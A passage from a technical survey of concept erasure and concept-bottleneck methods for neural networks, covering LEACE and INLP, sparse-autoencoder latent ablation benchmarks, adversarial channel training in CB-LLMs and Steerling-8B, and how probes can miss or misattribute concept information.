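LEACE does not prevent nonlinear recovery of a concept, so the later nonlinear layers of a deep network may recover it. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), researchers applied LEACE at the ninth layer of an image model to remove information about a picture's background, then let the model continue to train. A retrained linear probe at that layer fell to an AUC of 0.59, but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Linear probes could read the background again within the next two layers.

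The class means were equal at the ninth layer, but the classes still spread in different directions around their means. A ReLU layer can turn such a difference in spread into a difference in means. Suppose a feature is always 0 in one class and is −1 or 1 with equal probability in the other. Both means are 0. After ReLU, the first class still has a mean of 0, but the second has a mean of 0.5, so a linear probe can tell them apart. This is a good reason to edit every layer, as concept scrubbing does, when the aim is to remove a concept from the whole model.

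Some newer methods try to prevent nonlinear probes from recovering the concept. *Shielded Representations* (2023) uses the gradient of a neural-network probe instead of the weights of a linear one, which avoids INLP's loss of dimensions. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) projects the features into a smaller space and tries to make the classes overlap completely there. Shrinking the space makes the concept harder to recover but also leaves less room for other information. In some settings, nonlinear probes fall nearly to chance accuracy.

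### Switching off latents

Another way to delete a concept is to set the relevant SAE latents to zero. Zeroing latent $j$ removes the term $z_j d_j$ from the reconstruction. If a linear probe with weights $w$ is applied to the reconstruction, its score changes by exactly $z_j\,(d_j \cdot w)$.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, use this fact to choose which latents to switch off. Each latent gets the score

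$$(d_j \cdot w)\,(\bar z_j^{+} - \bar z_j^{-}),$$

where $\bar z_j^{+}$ is its average activation on texts with the concept and $\bar z_j^{-}$ its average on the others. If one unit of a latent raises the probe's score by 0.5, and the latent averages 2.0 on sports articles and 0.4 elsewhere, it scores 0.8. A latent that is equally active on both scores zero, however strong it is.

Their targeted probe perturbation score (TPP) then measures whether the deletion affected only its target. Write $A_j$ for the accuracy of the probe for concept $j$ before any deletion, and $A_{i,j}$ for its accuracy after the latents chosen for concept $i$ are off. With falls in accuracy counted as positive, the score is

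$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \max_i\,(A_i - A_{i,i}) - \max_{i \ne j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}).$$

Karvonen and colleagues write the differences with the opposite sign, which would give a successful deletion a negative score. The version above matches their results, in which higher scores are better.

For example, take two classes from a larger set of news topics, each with its own probe.

| Latents switched off | Sports probe | Business probe |
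|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 92% |
| Sports latents | 65% | 90% |
| Business latents | 91% | 70% |

The sports probe has both the largest intended fall, 30 points, and the largest side effect, 4 points, which occurs when the business latents are off. The score is therefore 26 points, or 0.26. It would be the same even if switching off the business latents had no effect on the business probe, so the score can be high even when some concepts do not separate well.

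On the language model Gemma-2-2B, with up to 50 latents switched off, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs clearly outscored standard ones. JumpReLU SAEs count a latent as active only above a learned threshold. But an untrained SAE with random weights also scored relatively well when latents were chosen without using a language model to check whether they were interpretable. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because about 9,000 of its latents were active at once, while the activations had only 2,304 dimensions. With that many active latents, deleting some of them can target a probe even if they have no clear meaning.

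TPP also keeps the same probes after deleting latents, whereas INLP trains a new probe each round. A drop in accuracy shows that the existing probe relied on the deleted latents, but a new probe might still detect the concept from the remaining latents.

### Taking out a misleading cue

Karvonen and colleagues' other test, based on a method called SHIFT, starts with a linear classifier trained to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could use gender, profession or both. The researchers then switched off the latents tied to gender and tested the classifier on a balanced set that also contained female professors and male nurses.

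If the deletion works, the classifier should get better at profession and worse at gender. The score is the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

$$S_{\text{SHIFT}} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{before}}},$$

where $A_{\text{best}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the desired concept. If that probe reached 95%, an improvement from 72% to 91% would score 0.83.

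The table shows the best result from any tested SAE, so a typical SAE would do worse. On Gemma, the classifiers relied mostly on profession, so the researchers reversed the task and removed profession instead.

| Model and professions | Concept removed | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professor or nurse | Gender | 72% → 91% | 77% → 52% |
| Pythia-70M, architect or journalist | Gender | 63% → 88% | 86% → 53% |
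| Gemma-2-2B, professor or nurse | Profession | 86% → 65% | 64% → 83% |
| Gemma-2-2B, architect or journalist | Profession | 80% → 55% | 69% → 94% |

In each row, one accuracy falls and the other rises. General damage to the features would have lowered both, so this is better evidence of selective deletion than a fall alone would be. The SAE design also affected the results. In the original SHIFT setup, standard SAEs at many points in Pythia raised profession accuracy from 59% to 88%, while a single TopK SAE raised it to 90%.

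### Weakening latents instead of deleting them

Many latents respond to more than one concept, so setting them to zero to suppress one concept can disrupt others. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways to suppress a concept, using both SAE latents and raw activations.

Their own method, APP, weakens an activation according to how likely it is to have come from the target concept. If $f_m(x)$ is the density of activation value $x$ on texts with concept $m$, then APP replaces $x$ with

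$$\left(1 - \frac{f_c(x)}{\sum_m f_m(x)}\right)x$$

for target concept $c$. Suppose a latent has the value 5 on a news article, and the densities of that value are 0.3 for sports and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 for the other topics. The probability that the value came from a sports article is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, so APP reduces it to 2. Values more than 2.5 standard deviations from the target concept's mean stay unchanged, because the density estimates are unreliable there.

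The table gives results for AG News on Gemma-2-2B, using an SAE with about 65,000 latents. The first measure is the drop in accuracy on the target topic minus the drop on the other topics, in points. The second is the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

| Method | Treatment of an activation | Extra fall on target: raw / SAE | Rise in perplexity: raw / SAE |
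|---|---|---|---|
| APP | Weakened by the probability that it came from the target | 34.7 / 60.1 | 0.39 / 0.23 |
| AURA | Weakened by how well the latent or dimension detects the target | 11.2 / 57.7 | 2.13 / 0.59 |
| Range masking | Suppressed if in the target's usual range | 8.1 / 58.7 | 1.03 / 0.54 |
| Adaptive dampening | Weakened by an amount that depends on distance from the target's mean | 5.0 / 59.2 | 0.55 / 0.36 |
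| Full masking | Set to zero | 9.6 / 60.2 | 16.91 / 4.76 |

When applied to SAE latents, full masking lowered the model's confidence in the target topic by only 0.6 points more than its confidence in the others, compared with 44.2 points for APP, although the two methods look equally selective on the preceding figures alone. On part-of-speech tags, full masking of SAE latents had no selective effect on accuracy.

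Across datasets and SAEs, suppressing latents worked better than suppressing raw activations in 38 of 40 comparisons with APP and all 40 with AURA, but in only 19 with full masking. The advantage of SAE latents thus depends on the suppression method. These comparisons are based on the model's predictions after suppression, so a newly trained probe might still detect the topic in the weakened latents.

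### Changing one concept without the others

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, asked whether a latent that responds to one concept also controls only that concept. They generated sentences from a grammar, so that each had a known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained several kinds of SAE on them. Most latents helped to predict only one of the four concepts. But each concept was spread over many latents, and a probe's accuracy generally kept rising until it used about ten of them. Deleting the best latent for a concept would therefore leave much of the concept readable from the others.

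The experiment tested control by setting the best latent for each concept to five times its highest value in training, adding back the SAE's reconstruction error, and running the rest of the language model. Probes at the model's last layer measured how much each concept had changed. Selectivity is the size of the intended change divided by the sum of the changes in unrelated concepts.

With few correlations in the training data, average selectivity ranged from 0.25 for a standard SAE on Gemma-2-2B to 0.84 for a TopK SAE on Pythia-70M. The denominator adds up several side effects, so a score can fall below 1 even when each side effect is smaller than the intended change. Still, changing a latent that had seemed specific to one concept often shifted several.

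Interactions between latents cannot explain this. When Mueller and colleagues changed two latents at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98 for the concepts they report. Each latent had its own side effects on the rest of the model.

These side effects arise when the edited activations pass through further layers, so they do not affect a linear head that reads the latents directly. Mueller and colleagues tested large increases rather than deletions, and they used simple artificial sentences, so the side effects of deletions in ordinary text could differ in size.

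### Concepts that survive a narrower model

In *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) reduced a model's capacity without targeting any particular concept. They trained smaller copies of Pythia-410M to imitate its predictions. The original has 1,024 dimensions per layer and the narrowest copy has 128. They then trained linear probes for six broad concepts on the averaged activations of layer 12, using 2,000 texts with each concept and 2,000 without it.

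| Concept | Original, width 1,024 | Copy, width 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| French | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| Code | 84.0% | 86.9% |
| Sports | 96.5% | 94.1% |
| Legal text | 97.8% | 97.4% |
| Medical text | 97.6% | 97.1% |

The average absolute change was 1.27 points. Each probe had only 800 test texts, so chance could account for differences of this size. All six concepts clearly remained readable.

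Sarkar and Deka calculated that the narrow copy had lost 88% of the original's features. They estimated from an SAE that the original has 28,665 features in this layer, and used a formula to work out that 128 dimensions have room for 3,446 of them. They did not check which features the copy kept. Their explanation is that hundreds of narrow features support a broad concept such as French, and enough of the important ones survive. This would fit the finding that a concept is often spread over many latents, but it remains untested on individual features. The copy also learned its own activations during training, so it could have arranged the six concepts in a new way.

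### When the probe finds the wrong feature

When researchers use a probe to remove a concept, they assume that the probe captures only that concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this assumption can be false even when the concept can be predicted perfectly from the features.

The proof uses a max-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Suppose biographies have a profession feature, which is positive for nurses and negative for professors, and a gender feature, which is positive for women and negative for men. Female nurses and male professors are common in the data, while male nurses and female professors are rare.

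| Biography | Profession, gender | After one round of INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Male professor | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Female professor | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Male nurse | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

The second feature alone identifies gender without error, but the nearest examples are then only 1 unit from the boundary. A probe that weights both features equally also makes no errors, and its nearest examples are about 1.41 units away. A max-margin probe for gender therefore uses profession too.

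INLP then projects out the direction (1, 1), and the last column shows the results. The projection removes profession information, so a profession classifier that made no errors before can no longer distinguish a female nurse from a male professor. It also leaves some gender information, which is still readable for the two rare groups. A second round would remove all the remaining information.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on real text with classifiers that did not use the unwanted concept, because they were trained only on texts with one value of it. In one task, the classifier predicted whether one sentence contradicts another, and the unwanted concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data given to INLP, repeatedly removing negation eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance, even though the classifier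 had not used negation. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%.

Stopping the removal early did not reliably help. In an artificial task, the classifier had to detect number words, and the unwanted concept was sentence length. The two labels agreed on 80% of texts. By the time accuracy began to fall, changing the length alone shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal. Kumar and colleagues also found that methods that use an adversary to remove concepts during training can fail.

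Their result challenges *Amnesic Probing* (2020), which introduced a test of whether a model uses a property that probes can read. The test removes the property with INLP and measures how much the model's predictions change. The results confirmed that models do not use every property that probes can read. But the test can wrongly indicate that a model uses a property, because INLP can damage a classifier that never used it. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) tries to improve the removal step by using those two methods.

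LEACE does not train a probe, but the correlation between profession and gender still affects it. If nurses are more often women, the profession feature is linearly associated with gender. LEACE has to remove that association, so it also changes the profession feature.

### Designs that answer the objection

One way to avoid removing a correlated label along with the concept is to hold that label fixed while searching for the concept. In some experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues trained each INLP probe on biographies from a single, randomly chosen profession. Among nurses alone, for example, the profession label cannot help to predict gender. This method preserves more information about profession, but a probe later trained on all the biographies may still use that information to predict gender.

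SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE, makes the features' overall mean the same for each value of the unwanted concept while preserving their covariance with the task label. The subgroup theorem of He and colleagues implies that if gender and profession are correlated, such an edit must leave a difference in means between men and women within at least one profession. A researcher must therefore choose whether to make the concept unreadable overall or within each class.

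Kumar and colleagues propose two checks that work with any removal method. The first is to apply the method to a classifier that does not use the concept, as in their own experiments, and confirm that it stays the same. The second is a spuriousness score that uses only the texts that break the correlation, such as biographies of male nurses and female professors:

$$\psi = \left|1 - \frac{A_{\text{rare}}}{A^{*}_{\text{rare}}}\right|.$$

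Here $A_{\text{rare}}$ is the classifier's accuracy on these texts, and $A^{*}_{\text{rare}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier that does not use the concept. If these accuracies are 60% and 80%, the score is 0.25. A classifier that ignores gender should score close to zero.

They also recommend pairs of texts that differ only in the concept, such as the same biography with a man's and a woman's name and pronouns. Training the model to give both versions the same features is meant to remove information about gender while keeping information about profession. How well this works depends on whether the pairs cover all the ways a text can reveal gender. Suitable pairs are hard to write for concepts such as sarcasm.

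### What a change in accuracy means

If accuracy falls after the removal, the classifier was using something that the removal took out. Controls are needed to tell whether this was the target concept. The SHIFT results are fairly convincing because profession accuracy rose as gender accuracy fell. If accuracy falls after many rounds of INLP and no other concepts were tested, the reason could be that little of the original features remained.

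If accuracy falls while the classifier stays fixed, this shows only that the classifier relied on the deleted part. If a new linear probe also fails, linear classifiers can no longer detect the concept, at least in data like the test set. The concept may still be present, since a neural network recovered gender from GloVe with 85.0% accuracy after the removal.

If accuracy does not fall after a concept is removed, the next test should be a probe for that concept. Suppose a film-review classifier stays as accurate after the latents for praise of the acting are switched off. If a new probe can still tell which reviews praise the acting, the removal missed part of the concept, and the result is little evidence about whether the classifier needs it. If even nonlinear probes fail, the classifier can predict the rating without that content. The classifier may never have used it, or other latents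 may supply enough information about the reviewer's opinion to compensate.

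## Models that place an unsupervised channel beside named concepts

The removal methods above edit features that a model has already learned. Some mixed models are instead trained to keep named concepts out of certain features. They have a layer of named concepts and, beside it, an unsupervised channel, which is a set of unlabelled dimensions for everything the named concepts don't cover. If the training works, a probe should fail to predict a named concept from the channel.

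### Why a text generator needs the channel

A language model scores every possible next token. Suppose its output layer received only four numbers, the scores for world, sports, business and technology news. "The striker beat the" and "The pitcher threw the" might both score 1 for sports and 0 for everything else. The model would then give both the same probabilities for the next token, whatever its output weights were. A longer list of concepts would help, but nobody can list everything that affects the next token, including grammar, names and the topic of the previous sentence.

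*Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* (Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) therefore added an unsupervised channel. According to Madsen and colleagues, an additional loss pushes the channel's vectors to be at right angles to those of the named concepts, so that the two carry different information.

Without such pressure, the channel can make the named concepts useless for control. Suppose the named sports score $c$ and an unlabelled dimension $u$ are both 1 on sports articles and 0 on others, and the output layer scores the word "match" as $0.5c + 3.5u$. If a user sets $c$ to 0 in a sports article, the score falls only from 4 to 3.5, and the model keeps writing about sports. The named score still detects sports articles perfectly, so testing detection would not reveal the problem.

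### Training the channel to forget

The text-generating version of CB-LLMs, by Sun and colleagues, uses a linear classifier to put this pressure on the channel. The underlying language model, Llama3-8B in the main experiments, turns the text so far into a vector. Two layers process this vector in parallel. The concept layer has one neuron per named concept and sets negative values to zero, and the unsupervised layer has unlabelled dimensions. A final linear layer uses both layers' outputs to score every token in the vocabulary.

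The concept loss $L_c$ trains the concept neurons on labelled texts, and the token loss $L_t$ is the usual penalty for poor next-token predictions. A third term, $\lambda R(W)$, penalises large weights only on the connections from the named concepts to the tokens. When both layers carry the same information, this penalty favours drawing it from the unsupervised layer.

The adversarial module works against this. A linear classifier $g$ receives the unsupervised layer's output $u(x)$ for text $x$ and predicts the concept. If $p_k(x)$ is the probability it gives to concept $k$, and $y_x$ is the correct concept, its detection loss over a dataset $D$ is

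$$L_d = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \log p_{y_x}(x).$$

Only the classifier learns from this loss. The unsupervised layer learns from a second one, the negative entropy of the classifier's predictions:

$$L_e = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_k p_k(x)\log p_k(x).$$

With four concepts and natural logarithms, the inner sum is 0 when the classifier is certain. It is about −0.94 for probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and reaches its minimum of about −1.39 when all four are 0.25. The layer therefore lowers its loss by making the classifier's predictions uniform, while the classifier keeps looking for whatever concept content remains. The full loss is

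$$L = L_c + L_t + L_e + L_d + \lambda R(W),$$

and all the parts train at the same time. Sun and colleagues discard the classifier once training ends.

### Steering with and without the module

The experiments used the class labels of four datasets as the named concepts, so there were never more than 14. To test steering, Sun and colleagues set the neuron for one concept to 100 and the others to 0, and let the model write 100 tokens without a prompt. A separate RoBERTa classifier then judged whether the text belonged to the chosen class. They measured text quality by the perplexity of the generated text under the ordinary Llama3-8B, where lower is better.

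In each cell below, the first figure is for the model with the adversarial module and the second is for the model without it. The last column adds a third figure, for Llama3-8B fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

| Dataset (number of concepts) | Concept detection | Steering success | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (2) | 96.4% / 96.8% | 82% / 57% | 116.2 / 59.2 / 84.7 |
| Yelp (2) | 98.6% / 98.3% | 95% / 69% | 13.0 / 12.4 / 6.6 |
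| AG News (4) | 94.4% / 94.2% | 85% / 52% | 18.3 / 17.9 / 12.5 |
| DBpedia (14) | 99.2% / 99.3% | 76% / 21% | 37.6 / 35.1 / 41.5 |

The module raised steering success by 25 to 55 percentage points but changed detection by less than half a point. These results would be expected if the unsupervised layer had been duplicating the named concepts, since duplication does not harm the neurons that detect them.

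Sun and colleagues describe steering without the module as close to random. This is accurate for SST-2, where a model that ignored the neurons would succeed half the time. Such a model would succeed 25% of the time on AG News and 7% on DBpedia. The models without the module did better than that on both datasets, so they responded to their named concepts, though weakly.

The module had little effect on text quality on three datasets, but it nearly doubled perplexity on SST-2. Sun and colleagues argue that differences of this size hardly matter, because perplexity can rise to around 500 when sentences are not fluent. Perplexity is a rough measure of quality, since repetitive text is easy to predict and so has low perplexity.

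They also built a chatbot with four named neurons. Two detect harmless and harmful requests, and two control whether the reply is harmless or toxic. The chatbot detected toxic requests with 99.96% accuracy, and 91.4% of its replies followed the chosen setting.

These results make it likely that the module removed some concept content from the channel, but they do not show how much is left. A neuron set to 100 could override a channel that still encodes the topic. The news and review models also began without a prompt, so the channel had no earlier text on another topic to encode. A harder test would give the model the start of a business story and turn on the sports neuron. Sun and colleagues also do not report probe accuracy for the unsupervised features, which would measure the remaining content directly.

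### What a fooled classifier can miss

The classifier's failure during training would not show that the information had been removed either. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), Elazar and Goldberg trained text encoders against a classifier that was trained to predict attributes such as the author's gender from the encoding. Even when that classifier did no better than guessing, a new one trained afterwards on the same encodings did substantially better.

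One reason is that the two sides learn at once, so the features can change faster than the classifier adapts. Suppose a classifier for two concepts gives a text a score of 3, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 0.95. If the unsupervised layer shrinks its output to a hundredth of its size, the score becomes 0.03 and the probability 0.51. The classifier now appears to fail, but the features still contain the same information. A new classifier, or the model's own output layer, could recover the concept by using weights 100 times as large.

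A linear classifier can also miss content that a linear output layer still uses. Suppose the channel has two features, $a$ and $b$, each either 1 or −1, and four kinds of text are equally common.

| Text | $a$ | $b$ | "goalkeeper": $a-b$ | "racket": $b-a$ | "loan": $a+b$ | "shopper": $-a-b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Tennis | −1 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
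| Banking | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Retail | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

As in the negation example, sports texts are those in which $a$ and $b$ differ. Both features have mean 0 for sports and for business, so the best logistic probe for sports gives every text a probability of 0.5. Yet each word score is a plain weighted sum, and the right word always gets the highest score. The channel alone would make the model write sports words in sports texts, whatever the named sports neuron was set to. A linear output layer can therefore use information that a linear probe cannot read, because the probe's limits apply to a single score but not to the choice among many words.

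A stronger check takes place after training, with the whole model frozen. A researcher collects the channel's values on texts the model was not trained on and splits them into two parts. The researcher then trains a new linear probe and a small neural network on one part to predict each named concept from those values, and tests both on the other part. Their accuracy should be close to that of always guessing the most common class.

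Two comparisons would help interpret the results. Running the same probes on a model trained without the adversarial module would show how much concept information the module removed. Running them on the concept layer would show whether they can find the concept at all. Both comparisons would be easy to run for CB-LLMs, which have at most 14 concepts and public code.

### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs, an interpretability company, built Steerling-8B, a much larger mixed model with 8 billion parameters. Madsen and colleagues trained it from the start with more than 33,000 named concepts. It generates text by filling in masked tokens within successive blocks, rather than strictly from left to right.

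A labelling model marked which concepts occur in each short passage of the training data, but not on which tokens. Steerling therefore gives every token a score between 0 and 1 for every named concept and combines the scores over the passage. If $k_t$ is a concept's score on token $t$, the predicted probability that the passage contains the concept is

$$1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t).$$

Scores of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5 on three tokens give 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.68. If any one token's score is close to 1, the result is too.

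Each named concept $i$ also has a learned vector $K_i$, and the model adds these vectors in proportion to the scores. It does the same with a much larger set of unknown concepts, which have no labels, scores $u_j$ and vectors $U_j$. The final vector $h$ on a token then splits into three parts,

$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat k = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat u = \sum_j u_j U_j,$$

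where the residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever the first two parts miss. The output layer is linear, so the score of every token is the exact sum of contributions from named concepts, unknown concepts and the residual.

This exactness holds by definition, even if the concept scores are random numbers, because $\varepsilon$ makes up the difference. The important thing is how the content is divided. Madsen and colleagues discourage reliance on the residual by randomly dropping it during training. They also train $\hat u$ to match $h$ minus the named part computed from the correct labels. Early in training, they often feed the output layer this correct named part instead of the model's own $\hat k$, so that training on the prediction task cannot push extra information into the named scores.

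Subtracting the named vectors from $h$ does not remove a concept that $h$ also holds along other directions. A separate independence loss is meant to deal with this. For $N$ masked tokens and vectors with $d$ dimensions, it is

$$L_{\text{indep}} = \frac{1}{d^2(N-1)}\left\|\sum_t (\hat u_t - \bar u)(\hat k_t - \bar k)^\top\right\|_F^2,$$

where $\bar u$ and $\bar k$ are averages over the tokens. The expression inside the norm is a table with one entry for every pair of dimensions, and the norm adds up the squared entries. An entry is zero when the two dimensions have no covariance. Only the part of the network that computes the unknown concepts learns from this loss, so the named concepts do not shift to accommodate it.

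The independence loss improves on requiring right angles between the vectors. It would penalise two vectors that both grow longer whenever the text is about sports, even if they are at right angles on every text.

### How far to trust the separation metric

Madsen and colleagues measure separation with the same quantity, computed on held-out text. They trained models with and without the concept module over three orders of magnitude of compute. They report that separation, detection of named concepts, and the share of the output that comes from named and unknown concepts together all improved as compute grew.

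That last measure counts named and unknown concepts together. If named concepts contribute 1 to a token's score, unknown concepts contribute 8, and the residual contributes 1, the measure is 0.9, although named concepts account for only a tenth of the total. The share can therefore rise even if the model depends mostly on unlabelled dimensions.

A low independence loss is also weaker evidence than a failed probe. The loss depends on the size of the vectors, so halving $\hat u$ cuts it to a quarter without making any concept harder to read. The loss is also divided by $d^2$, which grows with model width, so a wider model can have a lower loss with the same overlap if that overlap involves only a few dimensions. Either effect could account for part of the trend.

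Even a loss of zero would not guarantee that linear probes fail, because the loss compares $\hat u$ with the sum $\hat k$, not with each concept. Suppose two concepts have the same vector, so that $\hat k$ records only $k_1 + k_2$, while $\hat u$ records $k_1 - k_2$. If the two scores are independent and have equal variance, the sum and the difference have zero covariance. But a high $k_1 - k_2$ suggests that the first concept is present, so a linear probe on $\hat u$ could detect it. Steerling has far more named concepts than dimensions, so some combinations of scores must cancel out in $\hat k$.

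Madsen and colleagues argue that linear independence is exactly the property needed, because the output layer is linear. The goalkeeper example is a counterexample for control, because its two features have no covariance with the sports concept but still determine the choice of sports words.

Steering is not an independent check on Steerling either. Madsen and colleagues steer the model by adding a concept's vector to the activations in several layers before the split, which can change the named, unknown and residual parts at once. To suppress a concept, they also lower the scores of the tokens associated with it. Setting only the concept's named score to zero would better test whether the concept is confined to that score.

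Steerling's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. It is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the concept module, because the smaller amount of compute and the choice to fill in masked tokens could also contribute.

The controlled comparison between models with and without the module is more informative. Madsen and colleagues report that the module shifted the exponents of the scaling laws by a small, fixed amount, and conclude that the performance penalty does not grow with scale. Whether that conclusion holds depends on the size of the shift and which exponent it affects. If the exponents of two loss curves differed by 0.01, their ratio would change by about 7% over a thousandfold increase in compute. The module takes up a small share of a large model's parameters, about 4%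 in Steerling, compared with 89% in a model with 10 million parameters.

Guide Labs, which built the model, produced all these measurements, as well as a study of whether people understand the concept names. An outside group could test the separation without Guide Labs' metric by training new probes on $\hat u$ and $\varepsilon$ for a sample of the named concepts. The residual needs its own probes because the independence loss does not cover it.

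### Separation is not the same as low reliance

A classifier can take every answer from its unsupervised channel even when the channel has no covariance with the named concepts. In the negation example, the channel could store whether the phrase is positive. This value has no covariance with "good" or with "not", but the head could predict the label from it alone.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, directly measure how much a classifier relies on the channel. They run each classifier twice, once normally and once with the channel's value replaced by a value that does not depend on the input, such as the channel's average. Their sidechannel independence score is the share of inputs that get the same label both times. If 600 of 1,000 test inputs keep their label, the score is 0.6. Debot and Marra give a 95%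 margin of error of 2 percentage points for this example, but their formula yields about 4.3 points.

The method covers several designs, including Sawada and Nakamura's *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (2022), a model for images. As Debot and Marra describe it, the model predicts the label from a weighted sum of named and unsupervised concepts, and a network computes new weights for each input. They count these weights as part of the channel because the network could encode the label in them even if no unsupervised concept encoded it.

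To reduce reliance on the unsupervised channel, they add a training penalty for differences between the normal prediction and the one without the channel. In tests on two image tasks, models trained for accuracy without the penalty relied heavily on their channels, even when the named concepts were enough to determine the label and the head was flexible enough to use them. With the penalty, users could choose how much accuracy to give up for less reliance.

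The penalty sometimes reduced accuracy only slightly. On photographs of celebrities, a model with a linear head was 84.94% accurate without the penalty and 84.75% with it. The penalty shifted most of the weight from unlabelled dimensions to named concepts, such as grey hair for predicting whether a person is young.

On a task that involved adding two handwritten digits, linear heads had a much worse trade-off between accuracy and independence from the channel. The named concepts gave both digits, so no information was missing, but a weighted sum of these concepts cannot pick out the right total. Models with linear heads were very inaccurate unless they depended on the channel, while models with neural-network heads could be accurate without depending on it. A linear head may therefore need a channel to supply combinations of concepts, such as "not good", even when its list of concepts is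 complete.

Debot and Marra conclude that separation is neither sufficient nor necessary for a prediction to depend on named concepts. It is unnecessary because a head can give the channel no weight, which makes the channel's contents irrelevant. Other researchers had applied dropout to the channel, or trained the two paths separately, to make models use their named concepts more. Both methods reduced reliance on the channel less than the new penalty did.

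A text generator has to use the unsupervised channel for most of its word choices, so low reliance is not a sensible goal for it. Separation matters more, because it determines whether changing a named concept changes the text. For a classifier with a fairly complete list of concepts, the independence score is closer to what a user wants to know.

### When the named concepts are incomplete

Penalising the channel has a drawback when the list of concepts omits something the task requires. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured this by deleting most of the named concepts from two image datasets. They compared an existing model with only named concepts to their own model, which adds a 20-dimensional residual channel. They also trained a linear classifier on the true concept values as a reference.

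| Dataset | Named concepts | Without residual | With residual | Linear classifier on true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 112 | 71.3% | 71.8% | 100% |
| Birds, reduced list | 22 | 49.0% | 68.2% | 84.9% |
| Animals | 85 | 91.9% | 92.8% | 100% |
| Animals, reduced list | 9 | 68.4% | 91.8% | 76.2% |

The residual raised accuracy by less than a point with the full concept lists and by 19 to 23 points with the reduced ones. On the animals, it raised accuracy well above the 76.2% that a linear classifier could reach given the true values of the nine concepts, which suggests that the residual supplied information missing from the list.

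The gain on the birds is harder to interpret. The true values of the 22 concepts would have allowed 84.9% accuracy, so the model without a residual did badly mainly because it predicted the concepts poorly. Much of the gain may come from the residual making up for these errors.

Marcou and colleagues also take a different approach to control. CB-LLMs try to remove the named concepts from the channel, whereas this model keeps the connection and lets the channel follow when a user corrects a concept. For each input, it predicts a mean and variance for every concept score and residual value, and how they vary together. With one concept score $c$ and one residual value $r$, correcting the concept from its predicted mean $\mu_c$ to $c'$ moves the mean of the residual to

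$$\mu_r + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r,c)}{\operatorname{Var}(c)}\,(c' - \mu_c).$$

If the variance is 4 and the covariance is 2, the residual's mean rises by 2 when the user raises the score from −1 to 3.

This adjustment was not enough. When the residual had 500 dimensions, correcting the bird concepts left accuracy almost unchanged. Sun and colleagues found the same failure when they steered without their adversarial module. Marcou and colleagues fixed it by adding a loss that trains the model to predict the right label after all its concepts have been corrected. Corrections then worked about equally well with 20 and 500 dimensions. With a 20-dimensional residual and all 22 bird concepts corrected, the model's accuracy rose above 90%. A linear classifier given only the true concepts was less accurate, so the residual was adding information that the concepts lacked.

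They acknowledge a gap in the adjustment. The model predicts the means of both a concept and a residual value from the image, so the two can vary together across images even if the model predicts almost no covariance between them for any single image. Correcting the concept would then barely change the residual, which would still hold the uncorrected information. Both this study and Debot and Marra's used only images, so the size of these effects in text classifiers remains to be measured.

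## Tests of whether accuracy comes from the stated concepts

In a model with an unsupervised channel, unlabelled dimensions hold the information that the named concepts leave out. A bottleneck without this channel can store that information in its named concept scores instead. Concept scores leak when they contain information that helps predict the label but isn't part of the concepts' stated meaning. High accuracy is then weak evidence that the stated concepts are enough for the task.

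### How accurate scores can carry something else

Suppose a bottleneck scores film reviews on two concepts, praise for the acting and praise for the cast, which always occur together in this collection. A score above 0.5 means the concept is present. Half of the reviews with this praise and half of those without it are positive overall, so knowing whether the concepts are truly present doesn't help predict the label.

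| Review | Acting score | Cast score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise, positive | 0.9 | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| Praise, negative | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| No praise, positive | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| No praise, negative | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

Each score detects its concept without error. Yet a linear head that subtracts the second score from the first classifies every review correctly, because the exact value of the acting score also depends on the label. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would make them equal in every review and reduce accuracy to 50%.

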